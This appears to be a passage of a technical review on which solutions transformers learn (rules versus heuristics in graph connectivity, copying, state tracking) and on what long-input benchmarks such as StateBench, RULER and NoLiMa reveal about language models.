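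One reply is to analyse the whole model instead of single heads. In the programs extracted for nested parentheses, the model gives all tokens equal attention at depth four. At depths two and twelve, it weights opening and closing parentheses differently, and its later steps are more complicated. Although the attention patterns differ, the full programs are variants of one counting method. This answers the objection for these small models, but it does not support claims based on attention maps alone.

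### Explanations that hold only on familiar inputs

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) raise a problem that also affects whole-model explanations. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, they trained transformers on bracket languages and code completion, then simplified their internal representations with standard techniques, such as keeping only the main directions in which activations vary. The simplified versions matched the originals well on in-distribution inputs but less well on out-of-distribution ones. Sometimes the simplified version failed to generalise when the original did. In other cases it generalised better, so a researcher who studied it would have overestimated how well the original generalised.

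Simplification can cause this because it removes parts that seem unimportant on the inputs being tested. For instance, some models in the parentheses study used the first symbol only on unfamiliar strings. A researcher who pruned such a model on familiar strings might remove the part that controls its behaviour on unfamiliar ones, and conclude that it follows one of the two rules.

Researchers can check an explanation outside the training distribution. Huang and colleagues compared programs with models at up to three times the training length. This check is necessary because the programs they extracted using only training lengths might not match the models on longer inputs. But a 90% match on random inputs still allows disagreement on one input in ten, and random inputs may omit rare cases, such as the long carries that a five-column adder gets wrong.

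### From mechanisms to predictions

Internal evidence is most useful when it predicts errors that a tester can look for. For example, if a model computes parity separately from the rest of the order, its accuracy on the two should fall at different lengths, as Li and colleagues observed. The program for nested parentheses also points to a possible weakness. In a string of n tokens, one more open parenthesis changes the difference between the shares by only 1/n, so as the string grows, the model has to detect smaller differences to distinguish three open parentheses from four. A tester could therefore concentrate on long strings close to the depth limit instead of sampling strings at random.

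Such predictions can help a tester find weaknesses that nobody had thought to test for. But identifying a mechanism does not reveal all its limits, as the two-stage sorting models' failure on wide gaps shows.

Making the translation readable also weakens the evidence that it matches the model. The exact translation of the four-layer model covers every input if the linear replacement for layer normalisation is exact, but its 16 million lines are too many for anyone to read. The three-line version is easy to read, but the evidence that it matches the model comes from random strings. A tester would have to run both the model and the three-line version on strings where the most frequent character leads by a single occurrence to find out whether they still agree.

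## What decides which solution a model learns?

Neither tests nor internal analysis can cover every input, so two procedures may both fit the evidence. Knowing how the model was trained then helps to decide between them, because training makes some solutions more likely than others. Suppose a test result is ten times as likely from a model that learned the rule as from one that learned a heuristic. If training of this kind produces the rule in one model out of ten, the result raises the probability that the model learned the rule from 10% to about 53%. If it produces the rule in nine out of ten, the same result raises that probability from 90% to about 99%.

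Yang and colleagues cite Anil et al. (2022) among the evidence that neither model size nor the amount of data is usually critical for length generalisation. Later work has looked more at which examples a model trains on. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) distinguishes the length of the training strings, which determines what behaviours a learner can observe, from their number, which determines how reliably it learns them. A few long strings can therefore be more useful than many short ones. But an experiment with graphs shows that harder examples can also push a model towards a heuristic.

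### Finding connected nodes in a graph

A graph is a set of nodes, some pairs of which are joined by edges. Two nodes are connected if a path of edges leads from one to the other. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to identify all the connected pairs of nodes in a graph at once.

The input is a table A with one row and one column for each node. The entry for nodes i and j is 1 if an edge joins them or they are the same node, and 0 otherwise. The entries of the matrix power Aᵏ count the walks of k steps from one node to another, where a step may stay in place. An entry is therefore positive exactly when a path of at most k edges joins the two nodes. In a chain of four nodes, the entry for the two ends is 0 in A and A², and 1 in A³. The rule is to compute a high enough power of A and call two nodes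 connected if their entry is positive.

Attention suits this calculation because it combines three copies of its input, as queries, keys and values. If the input contains Aᵐ, the output can contain Aᵐ × Aᵐ × Aᵐ, which is A³ᵐ. A second layer can triple the exponent again, giving A⁹ᵐ.

| Stage | Highest power | Longest path detected |
|---|---|---|
| Input | A | 1 edge |
| After layer 1 | A × A × A = A³ | 3 edges |
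| After layer 2 | A³ × A³ × A³ = A⁹ | 9 edges |

A model with L layers that works this way can connect two nodes only if they are at most 3^L edges apart, so the limit for two layers is nine edges. Trained models of a simplified design matched this prediction. Two-layer models were at least 99% accurate only on pairs up to nine edges apart, and three-layer models only on pairs up to 27 edges apart.

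A competing heuristic is to count each node's neighbours. In a sparse random graph, nodes with many neighbours usually belong to the same large cluster, so a model can reasonably guess that two such nodes are connected without finding a path between them.

Ye and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on a billion random graphs of 20 nodes, in which each pair of nodes had an 8% chance of an edge. On held-out graphs from the same source, the models got almost every graph entirely right. The researchers then tested them on two other kinds of 20-node graph, one with two separate chains of ten nodes and the other with two separate cliques of ten (groups in which every node is joined to every other). The models got almost none of either kind entirely right. Adding layers and searching for better training settings did not help.

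These failures cannot be explained by greater length, because the graphs had the same number of nodes as those in training. The limit on path length cannot explain them either, because the longest path in a chain of ten nodes has nine edges, which is within the limit.

### Two channels in the weights

To find out why training led to the heuristic, the researchers analysed the simplified design, called a Disentangled Transformer. It has no feed-forward blocks, and it stores each layer's output next to the earlier outputs instead of adding them together.

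Renaming the nodes of a graph does not change which of them are connected. If every layer respects this symmetry, each block of its attention weights has only two free numbers, a and b. In the first layer, the part of the attention score that compares two rows of A is

score(i, j) = a × (A²)ᵢⱼ + b × dᵢ × dⱼ

where dᵢ is the number of neighbours of node i, plus one. The first term is the algorithmic channel. It is positive only for nodes at most two edges apart, and it leads to higher powers of A in later layers. The second term is the heuristic channel, which depends only on how many neighbours the two nodes have.

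In the graph with two cliques, every node has nine neighbours, so dᵢ is 10. The first term is 10a for two nodes in the same clique and 0 for two nodes in different cliques. The second term is 100b for every pair, so any positive b links the two cliques. In the graph with two chains, the second term is 9b for any two nodes that are not at the end of a chain, even if they are in different chains.

During training, unconnected pairs push b down, because a higher b makes the model more likely to call them connected. Connected pairs push it up. The balance is

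(sum of D over unconnected pairs) − (sum of D × (1 − φ)/φ over connected pairs)

where φ is the probability the model gives to a pair being connected, and D is how much a higher b would raise that pair's score. If the average over the training graphs is positive, training lowers b. If it is negative, training raises b.

If the model already gives a connected pair a probability of 0.99, the factor (1 − φ)/φ is about 0.01, so the pair has little effect. At a probability of 0.01, the factor is 99. In a two-layer model, the algorithmic channel adds nothing to the score of two connected nodes ten edges apart, whatever the value of a, so only the heuristic channel can raise it. One such pair can outweigh 99 unconnected pairs with the same D.

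Early in training, the model's predictions are uncertain for all connected pairs, so both channels grow. In a one-layer model, this phase lasted about 200 of 10,000 steps. The next phase depends on how many training graphs contain paths longer than the limit.

### Removing the graphs a model cannot solve

This analysis suggests fixing the problem by training only on graphs whose longest shortest path is within the limit. When Ye and colleagues removed every graph with connected nodes more than nine edges apart, the two-layer transformers generalised to the two chains and did better on the two cliques. In a one-layer model, whose limit is three edges, the same restriction raised the algorithmic channel's share of the weights to nearly 100%.

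The limit on path length in the training graphs can be neither too low nor too high. One-layer models trained on graphs with paths of at most two edges did not generalize to longer paths, while models that also saw paths of four edges relied on the heuristic. A small share of training graphs beyond the limit did no harm. A model could still get all the two-chain graphs right if the algorithmic channel held more than about 90% of the weights.

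Hard training examples can favor either the rule or the heuristic, depending on whether the model can represent the rule on those examples. In the flip-flop experiments, training on rare strings reduced errors. A two-layer transformer can represent the flip-flop rule on those strings, so they are evidence for the rule. But a two-layer transformer of the kind studied here cannot follow a path of ten edges, so a graph with such a path only makes the heuristic more useful.

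The proofs cover less than the experiments, because they apply only to the simplified design with non-negative weights. The proof that training removes the heuristic channel also assumes that the pressure from unconnected pairs outweighs the pressure from connected ones, which is much of what needs to be proved. Restricting the data makes this assumption more plausible but does not guarantee it. The "standard" transformers in the experiments are also unusual, because they replace softmax with a function that sets negative scores to zero and divides the rest by the number of tokens. It is an open question whether softmax attention would respond to the data in the same way.

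### Varied distances favour copying by content

*From Shortcut to Induction Head* (Kawata, Song et al., 2025) studies a case where the model can solve every training example. Each string contains a trigger token twice, and after the second trigger the model has to repeat the token that followed the first. In every training string, the number of irrelevant tokens before the first trigger, ℓ, equals the number between the token to be repeated and the second trigger.

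For ℓ = 3, the second trigger is at position 9 and the answer is at position 5. A model can find the answer by induction, copying the token that followed the earlier trigger, or by a positional shortcut, copying the token halfway through the string. As in the parentheses experiments, both procedures fit every training string. They can give different answers when the two gaps are unequal. If one irrelevant token comes before the first trigger and five come between the answer and the second trigger, the right answer is at position 3, but the shortcut still copies position 5.

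The researchers analysed a one-layer model after a single large training step on each of its two weight matrices. The shortcut needs a separate link between positions for every value of ℓ. The strength of each link is roughly proportional to q/ℓ, where q is the share of training strings with that ℓ. Dividing by ℓ reflects the fact that attention starts out evenly spread, so that each token counts for less in a longer string. Induction uses the same link at every distance, so its strength is proportional to the sum of all these values. The max-sum ratio compares the strongest positional link with that sum:

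R = (largest q/ℓ) / (sum of q/ℓ over all ℓ)

| Values of ℓ in training, all equally common | R |
|---|---|
| 3 only | 1 |
| 3 to 8 | 0.27 |
| 10 to 15 | 0.20 |

Longer distances and more varied distances both lower R. If several tokens can act as triggers, the signal for induction is divided among them. Kawata and colleagues prove that the model learns to copy correctly for all gaps if R is below a threshold inversely proportional to the number of triggers. If R is above a second threshold of the same order, the model fails on some strings. The theorem does not give the thresholds' exact values or cover the range between them.

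Longer training strings take more compute to process, so the researchers also worked out which mixture of distances brings R down to 1 divided by the number of triggers with the least compute. In that mixture, ℓ runs from 1 to the number of triggers, and the share of each ℓ is proportional to its size. With four triggers, the shares of ℓ = 1, 2, 3 and 4 would be 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, which gives R = 1/4.

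In experiments with the one-layer model, accuracy on strings with unequal gaps generally rose as the range of training distances widened, and tasks with more triggers needed a wider range. Many wrong answers were the tokens a positional shortcut would select. A three-layer transformer trained in the usual way showed the same trend, but the transition was more gradual. The result is therefore less likely to depend on the one-layer model's single training step or on its input, which already includes the preceding token at each position. The test strings were no longer than the longest training strings, so the experiments test performance on rearranged sequences and do not measure length generalisation.

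### Length that carries over from another task

Training data for other tasks can also affect which solution a model learns. In *Extrapolation by Association*, Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained six-layer transformers on short examples of one task together with longer examples of a related one.

| Main task and longest training example | Related task and longest training example |
|---|---|
| Addition with reversed digits, 16 digits | Sums without carries, and marking where carries occur, 32 digits |
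| Addition with reversed digits, 16 digits | Subtraction with reversed digits, 32 digits |
| Copying a string, 16 characters | Finding the character that followed an earlier substring, 32 characters |
| Reversing a string and switching upper and lower case, 16 characters | Each of the two operations separately, 32 characters |
| Searching a maze with backtracking, 32 nodes | Finding the shortest path, 64 nodes |

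Models trained on the main task alone failed beyond its training length. Models also trained on a longer related task often succeeded on the main task up to the related task's length, although all their training examples of the main task were shorter. Longer inputs alone were not enough, since addition did not improve when the longer task was copying the first number, and copying a string did not improve when the longer task was reversing one.

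The effect varied considerably among five seeds with the same data, and accuracy on sums of 17 to 32 digits rose and fell during training. Accuracy stayed low on sums of more than 32 digits, which were longer than anything in either task. The joint training therefore extended the models' range without giving them a procedure that works at any length. The test sums were also random, so few contained long carries.

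Cai and colleagues also checked whether the two tasks relied on the same attention heads, by ablating each head in turn and measuring how much accuracy fell on each task. When the main task generalised better, the two tasks usually depended on more similar heads. This is only a correlation, and the shared heads could implement a heuristic as easily as a rule.

Pretraining on ordinary text may have a similar effect. The researchers fine-tuned successive pretraining checkpoints of SmolLM-360M, a small language model, on addition and on mazes. Later checkpoints generalised better to longer inputs, even though before fine-tuning the model could not do the addition task and had never seen the tokens for the maze nodes. A pretrained model's solution is therefore hard to predict from its fine-tuning data alone.

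### When attending to the wrong step costs nothing

In *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) studied models that write out every step. Each input is a chain of instructions, such as b = a + 2 and c = b + 5 on a clock with six positions. Starting from a = 1, the model has to write b = 3 and then c = 2. At each step it must find the right instruction and apply it to the current value.

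The paper proves that a one-layer softmax transformer without positional encoding can learn this from chains of one and two steps. If the instructions are rotations, as on the clock, the model then solves much longer chains, up to a length that grows as a power of the vocabulary size. If the instructions can be any permutation of the values, the guarantee covers only chains a constant factor longer than those in training. In experiments, models trained on short chains of rotations were nearly perfect on much longer ones, while models trained on permutations of five values soon failed as the chains grew.

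Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to distractors, which are wrong instructions that happen to give the right next value. Of the 120 permutations of five values, 24 map a given value to another given value. A model that attends to a distractor still answers correctly, so training does little to correct its attention. On longer chains, this poorly focused attention becomes too diluted. The model has learned how to apply each instruction, so its failures on long chains are execution errors, which arise because the training examples did not penalize them.

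However, the share of distractors alone does not seem to explain the experiments. If the instructions are drawn at random, one in five permutations is a distractor at any given step, which is close to the one in six rotations on a six-position clock. The theory assumes a larger difference because its clock can have many more positions than there are values to permute.

The proof relies on training in stages. The feed-forward part first learns single steps with attention fixed, and then training moves to the attention weights, most of which stay at zero. For permutations, the researchers add self-training, in which the model trains on its own answers to chains it can already solve. Each round doubles the length it can handle. In the experiments, several rounds brought models trained on permutations up to the level of those trained on rotations.

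*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) also reports generalisation from easy examples. A transformer trained on problems requiring at most four steps could solve problems requiring up to eleven. All the inputs were chains of length 12, so the harder problems required more steps but not longer inputs.

### Where the findings agree

In all these studies, the mix of training examples influences which solution a model learns. The results also suggest that an example is helpful if the model can solve it by the rule and the heuristic either fails on it or has to become more complicated to solve it.

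This explains why the advice about difficulty differs between the two tasks. In the copying task, one attention step can reach any earlier token, so the model can still solve examples with longer distances, and these weaken the shortcut. Each layer only triples the reach in the graph task, so longer paths eventually become unsolvable and strengthen the heuristic. To predict the effect of harder examples, a developer has to know roughly what the architecture can represent.

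The studies are less clear about whether the training data is enough to determine the solution. Cai and colleagues' models were trained on the same data and still differed from seed to seed. Depth and weight decay changed which rule models learned from the same parentheses, and the scale of the initial weights had the same effect in Gatmiry and colleagues' sorting experiments. The training data therefore affects which solutions are likely, but we can seldom identify a particular model's solution from the data alone.

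### Is the simpler solution the one that generalises?

A common explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn simple solutions. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) reviews evidence that transformers have a stronger simplicity bias than LSTMs. Zhou and colleagues only conjectured that transformers learn the shortest RASP program that fits the data, though the 2026 paper credits them with showing it.

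The copying task fits the idea well. With one distance and one trigger, the shortcut and induction each need a single link. Every new distance adds a link to the shortcut but none to induction, so varying the distance makes induction the simpler solution. Every new trigger adds a link to induction, which is why the threshold falls with more triggers. The data thus determine which solution is simpler, and the model tends to learn that one.

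In the graph task, simplicity cannot determine which solution the model learns. Each channel has one number per block of weights, so the rule and the heuristic are equally simple by that measure. Training strengthens the heuristic because it reduces errors on graphs where the model cannot carry out the rule far enough to get the right answer.

The number of layers a solution needs is no better guide, since one-layer solutions generalised worse than two-layer ones for sorting but better for finding the minimum. A prediction based on simplicity needs a good measure of simplicity, and researchers don't yet have one that works for all of these tasks.

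## What do long-input benchmarks show about large language models?

The researchers who studied graphs, copying and sorting chose every example their models trained on. People who test large language models usually have only the finished model, and few developers publish the training data. They therefore rely on long-input benchmarks, which are sets of problems with texts of up to hundreds of thousands of tokens and a fixed scoring method. A low score may reflect a heuristic, an execution error or a rule that the architecture cannot express, and a model may score high only because it knows the format.

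### Four tiers of variable assignment

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) introduces StateBench. In each problem, the model gets starting values for 2, 4, 8 or 16 variables, followed by up to 64,000 updates, and must report the final values. The problems fall into four tiers, which differ in what an update may do.

| Tier | What an update does | In code | A task at this level |
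|---|---|---|---|
| R-trivial | Sets a value that never changes | `let x = 4` | Has a certain symbol occurred yet? |
| Aperiodic | Replaces the value with a new one | `x = 4`, later `x = 2` | The flip-flop language |
| Soluble | Changes the value by a given amount | `x = x + 5` | Parity |
| General finite | Copies or swaps values between variables | `x = y` | Rearranging five objects |

Each tier includes the ones above it. The order rests on Krohn and Rhodes's 1965 theorem that any system with finitely many states can be built by chaining simple parts, each of which reacts to the input and to the states of the parts before it. For r-trivial tasks, the parts are switches that can be set only once. Aperiodic tasks need flip-flops, and soluble tasks also need counters that return to zero after a prime number of steps. General finite tasks need parts that no combination of flip-flops and counters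 can replace.

The researchers use these tiers to compare architectures. Every finite-state task with a program in basic C-RASP is in the aperiodic tier, but some tasks in that tier have no such program. If a standard assumption of complexity theory holds, an idealised transformer whose numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the input length can solve every soluble task and no others. Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent design, can solve the tasks in all four tiers if its updates can reverse the sign of what it has stored.

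### One source for all four versions

To make the tiers comparable, the researchers write a general finite problem and derive the other three from it. The source problem mixes swaps, each made of three copies through a temporary variable, with 1 to 64 assignments of new constants. For the soluble version, they replace each copy with an addition that gives the same result and wraps around at some maximum. For the aperiodic version, they replace each copy with the copied value itself. In the r-trivial version, every assignment repeats the variable's starting value.

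In the following example, a starts at 4, b at 7 and the temporary variable t at 0, and the scale wraps round at 10.

| Step | General finite | Soluble | Aperiodic | R-trivial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | t ← a | t ← t + 4 | t ← 4 | t ← 0 |
| 2 | a ← b | a ← a + 3 | a ← 7 | a ← 4 |
| 3 | b ← t | b ← b + 7 | b ← 4 | b ← 7 |
| 4 | a ← 9 | a ← 9 | a ← 9 | a ← 4 |

The first three versions end with a = 9, b = 4 and t = 4, while the last ends with the values it started with. All four have the same number of variables and update them in the same places. The median prompt in every tier has between about 1,160 and 1,340 tokens, so length cannot explain a large difference between tiers.

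The researchers measured density as the share of steps at which changing a variable's value could affect the final result. The median is 8% in the two easier tiers, r-trivial and aperiodic, where most sequences are therefore sparse, and about 75% in the two harder tiers, where most are dense. They also measured Python functions from CruxEval, a test of code understanding, and found peaks at both very low and very high shares, so real code includes both sparse and dense problems.

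Sparse sequences in StateBench may still have only short gaps. In the aperiodic version, only the last assignment to each variable matters. If the swaps pick pairs of variables at random, the last 100 swaps involve all 16 variables more than 99.99% of the time. A model that read only the last 300 updates would then get nearly every aperiodic problem right, even with 64,000 updates. The r-trivial version is easier still, because any mention of a variable gives its value. A model could therefore score well on these tiers with a window heuristic, which the sparse flip-flop test would expose.

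### Models trained on StateBench

The researchers trained models with 275 million weights on problems with 8 to 256 updates, then tested them on problems with up to 64,000 updates, 250 times as many as in the longest training problem.

| Architecture | R-trivial and aperiodic tiers | General finite tier |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer without positional encoding | Accurate up to 256 updates, worse immediately beyond | Not fully learned even at training lengths |
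| Transformer with RoPE | Accurate up to about 10 times the training length | Not fully learned even at training lengths |
| Gated DeltaNet, no sign reversal | Perfect up to 64,000 updates | Perfect up to 256, worse immediately beyond |
| Gated DeltaNet, with sign reversal | Perfect up to 64,000 updates | Accurate up to about 10 times the training length |

On the soluble tier, both kinds of Gated DeltaNet generalised perfectly, but the transformers did not. Hybrid models, which combine attention with Gated DeltaNet layers, behaved much like their recurrent part.

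The transformers' failure on the r-trivial tier is the most informative result, because earlier proofs show that even a fixed-precision transformer can express the rule for every r-trivial task at all lengths. Simple dilution is an unlikely cause of the failure, because every later assignment repeats the right value, so longer texts contain more useful tokens. But a model must still pair each variable's name with the value next to it. Without a positional encoding, it has to infer which tokens are neighbours, and this may become harder as the text grows, though the researchers did not test it.

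The general finite results are consistent with a limit on what the transformers can express, since they could not fully learn even the training lengths. Gated DeltaNet with sign reversal can express the rule and learned it perfectly at the training lengths, so that limit cannot explain its decline on longer inputs.

Gated DeltaNet without sign reversal solved the soluble tier, despite an earlier proof that it could not compute parity. That proof assumed exact arithmetic. The researchers construct an example with rounding in which one symbol changes the stored pair from (9/25, 8/25) to (10/25, 7/25) and the next changes it back. With exact arithmetic, the pair would settle on one value. Nobody has shown that the trained models use rounding this way, but a proof that an architecture cannot express a rule may not hold when the model's arithmetic differs from what the proof assumes.

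*FLASH PD-SSM* (Carzaniga, Menet and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap on four smaller tasks. Models trained on sequences of up to 40 symbols had to give the final state after 40 to 256 symbols. A transformer averaged 47.7%, compared with 35% for guessing, while a recurrent design called PD-SSM averaged 98.8%. The transformer's scores varied widely between tasks. It scored 52.2% on parity but 90.4% on "even pairs", which asks whether a string made up of two symbols switches between them an even number of times. This is true exactly when the first and last symbols match, so a model can ignore everything in between.

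Carzaniga and colleagues take high accuracy on longer strings as a sign that a model has learned to emulate the automaton, because shortcuts that work only at one length would fail the test. A heuristic that rarely fails at any length, such as the five-column adder, could still pass.

### Pretrained models and six text formats

The researchers also tested language models that had no special training for StateBench. The largest were Olmo-3 and Olmo-3-Hybrid, each with 7 billion weights. The models had trained on texts of up to 8,000 tokens and later on texts of up to 64,000, but the tests went up to 128,000. The models had to choose among five possible final states, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

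Most models did well on the r-trivial tier. On the aperiodic tier, the 7-billion-weight models reached only about 90% accuracy, and accuracy declined even within the first 8,000 tokens. On the general finite tier, every model was at chance at every length. Some of these problems have only about ten updates, so length cannot explain the failure on them. Limited expressive power cannot explain it either, because handling a few updates does not require a procedure that works at all lengths. These models apparently had no working procedure for the task as the prompt presented it. As with the 2023 flip-flop tests in English, some may also have misunderstood the prompt.

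Those figures are optimistic because the researchers wrote each problem in six formats and reported each model's best result. The formats describe integer variables in code, spreadsheet cells, painted cubes, people moving between rooms, coloured status lights, and "magic numbers" hidden in an essay. The last one imitates RULER, a long-text benchmark from 2024. Two lines show how different the wording is:

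- **Spreadsheet:** `Enter 8 in cell A1.`
- **RULER:** `One of the special magic numbers for hollow is: 9931280.`

Models did much better on problems in the RULER format than on the same problems about spreadsheet cells. On the r-trivial tier, small models were nearly perfect in the RULER format and close to chance with spreadsheets. In the RULER format, the 7-billion-parameter models also stayed accurate on longer sequences, and results varied less.

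A program that tracks variables gives the same answers whatever their names are, so this difference is evidence against the view that the models apply one general rule. One possible cause is familiarity, since RULER had been public for two years and developers may train on similar text. Another is that some names and numbers are easier to tell apart. "Hollow" and "golden" are distinct words, while "A1" and "B1" are nearly alike, and a long number is easier to tell from other numbers than an 8 is. To separate these causes, a tester could keep RULER's names and numbers but change its sentences. A sharp drop in the score would suggest that familiarity with the sentences was a cause.

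### Frontier models on StateBench

Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all released in September 2026, had to write out the final state instead of choosing it from a set of options, so chance is close to zero. They did well on the r-trivial and aperiodic tiers, but fell to chance on the soluble and general finite tiers when inputs reached between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

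These results are strong evidence that current models are unreliable on long, dense sequences, but they do not show why the models fail. The median StateBench problem has 49 updates and somewhat more than 1,000 tokens, so the failures occur at hundreds or thousands of updates. A model that made 99.9% of updates correctly and never fixed a mistake would complete 3,000 updates without error only 5% of the time. A model with the right procedure could therefore produce the same scores. The aperiodic tier avoids this problem because each assignment overwrites any earlier mistake about that variable.

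The paper calls these models reasoning models but does not state how much they could write before answering, or whether they could use tools. With a code interpreter, a model could run the assignments as a program and would not have to track anything itself. Without one, it would have to write out every update, and 3,000 updates at ten tokens each would take 30,000 tokens. A model that writes out every update is not limited to what a transformer can express in a single pass. If a small output limit forced it to skip steps, its score would reflect that limit more than the model's ability.

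A tester could learn more by giving the same models a large budget and recording the first update they get wrong. Execution errors should be scattered, while a heuristic should fail on particular types of update, such as a swap involving a variable that has not appeared for a long time.

### Needles in a haystack

The hard problems in StateBench are dense, whereas most other long-input benchmarks require the model to find only a few sparse facts. The best-known design is the needle-in-a-haystack test, which Greg Kamradt published in 2023. The tester inserts one sentence (the needle) at a chosen depth in a long, unrelated text (the haystack) and asks the model a question it can answer only from the needle. Repeating this at many depths and text lengths shows where the model fails to find the needle.

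A model can often pass a needle-in-a-haystack test by matching words. If the needle is "One of the special magic numbers for hollow is: 9931280" and the question asks for the magic number for hollow, the model only has to find the earlier "hollow" and copy the number that follows. Induction, which small transformers learn for associative recall, is enough for this. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) adds that the needle is easier to find because it is unrelated to the surrounding text, and that the needle's length and complexity limit the kind of evidence a test can use.

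RULER, by Hsieh and colleagues, extended the needle test in 2024 with several kinds of needle, chains of variables and questions about documents. They tested 17 models with advertised limits of at least 32,000 tokens on 13 such tasks. Most were nearly perfect on the plain needle test, but only about half still performed satisfactorily on RULER at 32,000 tokens. Later models did better. GPT-4o correctly answered 90.4% of the questions in RULER's first document task at 4,000 tokens and 88.2% at 128,000. On the second document task, its score fell from 71.2% to 63.2% over the same range.

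### Removing the shared words

*NoLiMa* (2025) introduced a benchmark in which the question and the needle have almost no words in common. For example, the needle might be that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question might be which character has been to Dresden. To find the needle, the model has to use the fact that the opera house is in Dresden. In a harder version, the question is who has been to Saxony, so the model also has to connect Dresden to Saxony. The haystacks are book passages in random order.

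GPT-4o's score fell from 99.3% on short texts to 69.7% at 32,000 tokens, and most other models fell below half their short-text scores. Accuracy fell much less when the questions shared words with the needle. Models that wrote out their reasoning also declined, but the researchers limited that reasoning to 1,536 tokens, far fewer than current models use.

The newest scores come from *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), which tested two small open models on this benchmark and on a document task from RULER.

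| Model and test | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, *NoLiMa* | 36.7% | 32.9% | 27.2% | 17.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RULER documents | 86.4% | 82.4% | 80.8% | 77.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, *NoLiMa* | 30.6% | 19.4% | 10.3% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, RULER documents | 85.2% | 80.0% | 77.0% | 75.4% |

Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B both keep almost 90% of their RULER score as the input grows from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. On the test without shared words, Qwen2.5-7B loses more than half of its score and Qwen3-4B loses 87%. Scores on this test are already low at 4,000 tokens, and the reason may be that small models don't know where an opera house stands. The decline with length is therefore more relevant here than the level. Neither model is close to the frontier, so the table does not show how well the best models of 2026 would do.

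A heuristic of searching by shared words does not explain why GPT-4o was almost perfect on short texts without them. An execution error can explain both that result and the models' apparent reliance on shared words. As an invented example, suppose a needle with shared words gets an attention score 12 above the other tokens, while one related only in meaning gets a score 8 above them. Among 1,000 tokens, the two needles receive 99% and 75% of the weight. Among 32,000, they receive 84% and 9%. The model could follow the same procedure in both cases and still fail to find the second needle in the longer text. An actual test would have to measure the scores.

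The table from 2026 also includes Self-Extend, a method that squeezes large distances between tokens into a smaller range without retraining the model. On the test without shared words, Self-Extend barely changed either model's score at 4,000 tokens, but at 32,000 it raised Qwen2.5-7B from 17.2% to 22.8% and Qwen3-4B from 4.0% to 8.0%. This suggests that large distances cause part of the decline on long texts. Most of the decline remained, so distance is at most one of several causes.

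Other text can also make the needle harder to pick out. *UNREAL* (2026) kept the passage containing the needle in the input and varied the other passages. Passages that a search method had selected as relevant to the question lowered the score more than the same number of random passages, and the gap grew with the number of passages. As in a dense flip-flop string, the model has to choose between several plausible candidates.

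### Padding a problem with irrelevant text

A needle test varies the text around a fact but usually requires the model only to retrieve that fact. Padding tests start from a problem that a model can already solve, such as a short reasoning question, and add irrelevant text. Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg (2024), in *Same Task, More Tokens*, made several versions of each question with padding of different lengths, types and locations. In every version of the data, the models reasoned notably worse at lengths far below their technical limits. Models that were better at predicting the next word tended to do worse on these questions, so next-word prediction, the usual measure of a language model, would not have revealed the problem.

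A model could answer wrongly in such a test because it did not find the facts, or because it found them but could not use them. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these two causes in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They split each problem into the evidence and the question, put the evidence at the beginning and the question at the end, and filled the space between them with essays. In one task, the evidence lists the values of 50 variables and the model must add three of them. The other tasks came from public tests of school mathematics (GSM8K), multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU) and programming (HumanEval).

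In a separate run, Llama-3.1-8B was asked to recite the evidence and the question word for word. With inputs of 30,000 tokens, it did this perfectly for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, as often as with short inputs, but its accuracy on the problems themselves dropped by 24.2%.

This is less conclusive than the term "perfect retrieval" implies. A model recites a passage by copying one token after another, with each token helping it find the next, whereas adding three variables requires looking up three separate places by name. A model might be able to recite the passage but fail to look up the variables, especially as it did the recital in a different run with a different instruction.

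### Spaces and masks

To make the padding less distracting, Du and colleagues then replaced the essays with blank spaces. Accuracy at 30,000 tokens still fell on every task for both open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. In a further experiment, they masked the padding so that the model could attend only to the evidence and the question, which stayed 30,000 positions apart.

| Task | Llama, no padding | Llama, 30,000 masked tokens | Mistral, no padding | Mistral, 30,000 masked tokens |
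|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three of 50 variables | 97.0% | 47.0% | 66.0% | 32.0% |
| School mathematics | 86.1% | 66.5% | 64.5% | 49.4% |
| Multiple choice | 62.8% | 41.7% | 53.8% | 42.0% |
| Programming | 57.3% | 7.3% | 34.8% | 26.9% |

The masked tokens receive no attention weight, so dilution cannot cause this drop. Distance probably causes it, although 30,000 tokens is within the advertised limit of both models. Some of the drop may come from the masking itself, since their training presumably included no gap of 30,000 empty positions. On the programming task, Llama lost 50 points with masked padding but only about 19 with visible spaces.

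Another version of the test comes close to isolating the effect of the number of visible tokens. The researchers put the spaces first and the evidence directly before the question. Both models use RoPE, which depends only on the distance between tokens, so the evidence and the question have the same relative positions as in the short prompt. Accuracy at 30,000 tokens still fell by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral. Dilution of attention over the spaces is a plausible cause, though 30,000 spaces in a row are also unusual text, which may itself lower accuracy. Du and colleagues conclude that length by itself lowers accuracy. Their two experiments suggest more specifically that distance and the number of visible tokens can each lower it.

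Both explanations point to execution errors, and an experiment supports this. The researchers had Mistral recite the relevant evidence, then solve the problem in a new, short prompt containing only what it had recited. On school mathematics problems padded with 26,250 tokens of essays, accuracy rose from 35.5% to 66.7%. The model had no outside help, since it selected the evidence itself. Its accuracy without padding also rose, from 70.6% to 76.2%, so a small part of the gain is unrelated to length. On RULER's document tasks, the same method raised GPT-4o's score by at most four points.

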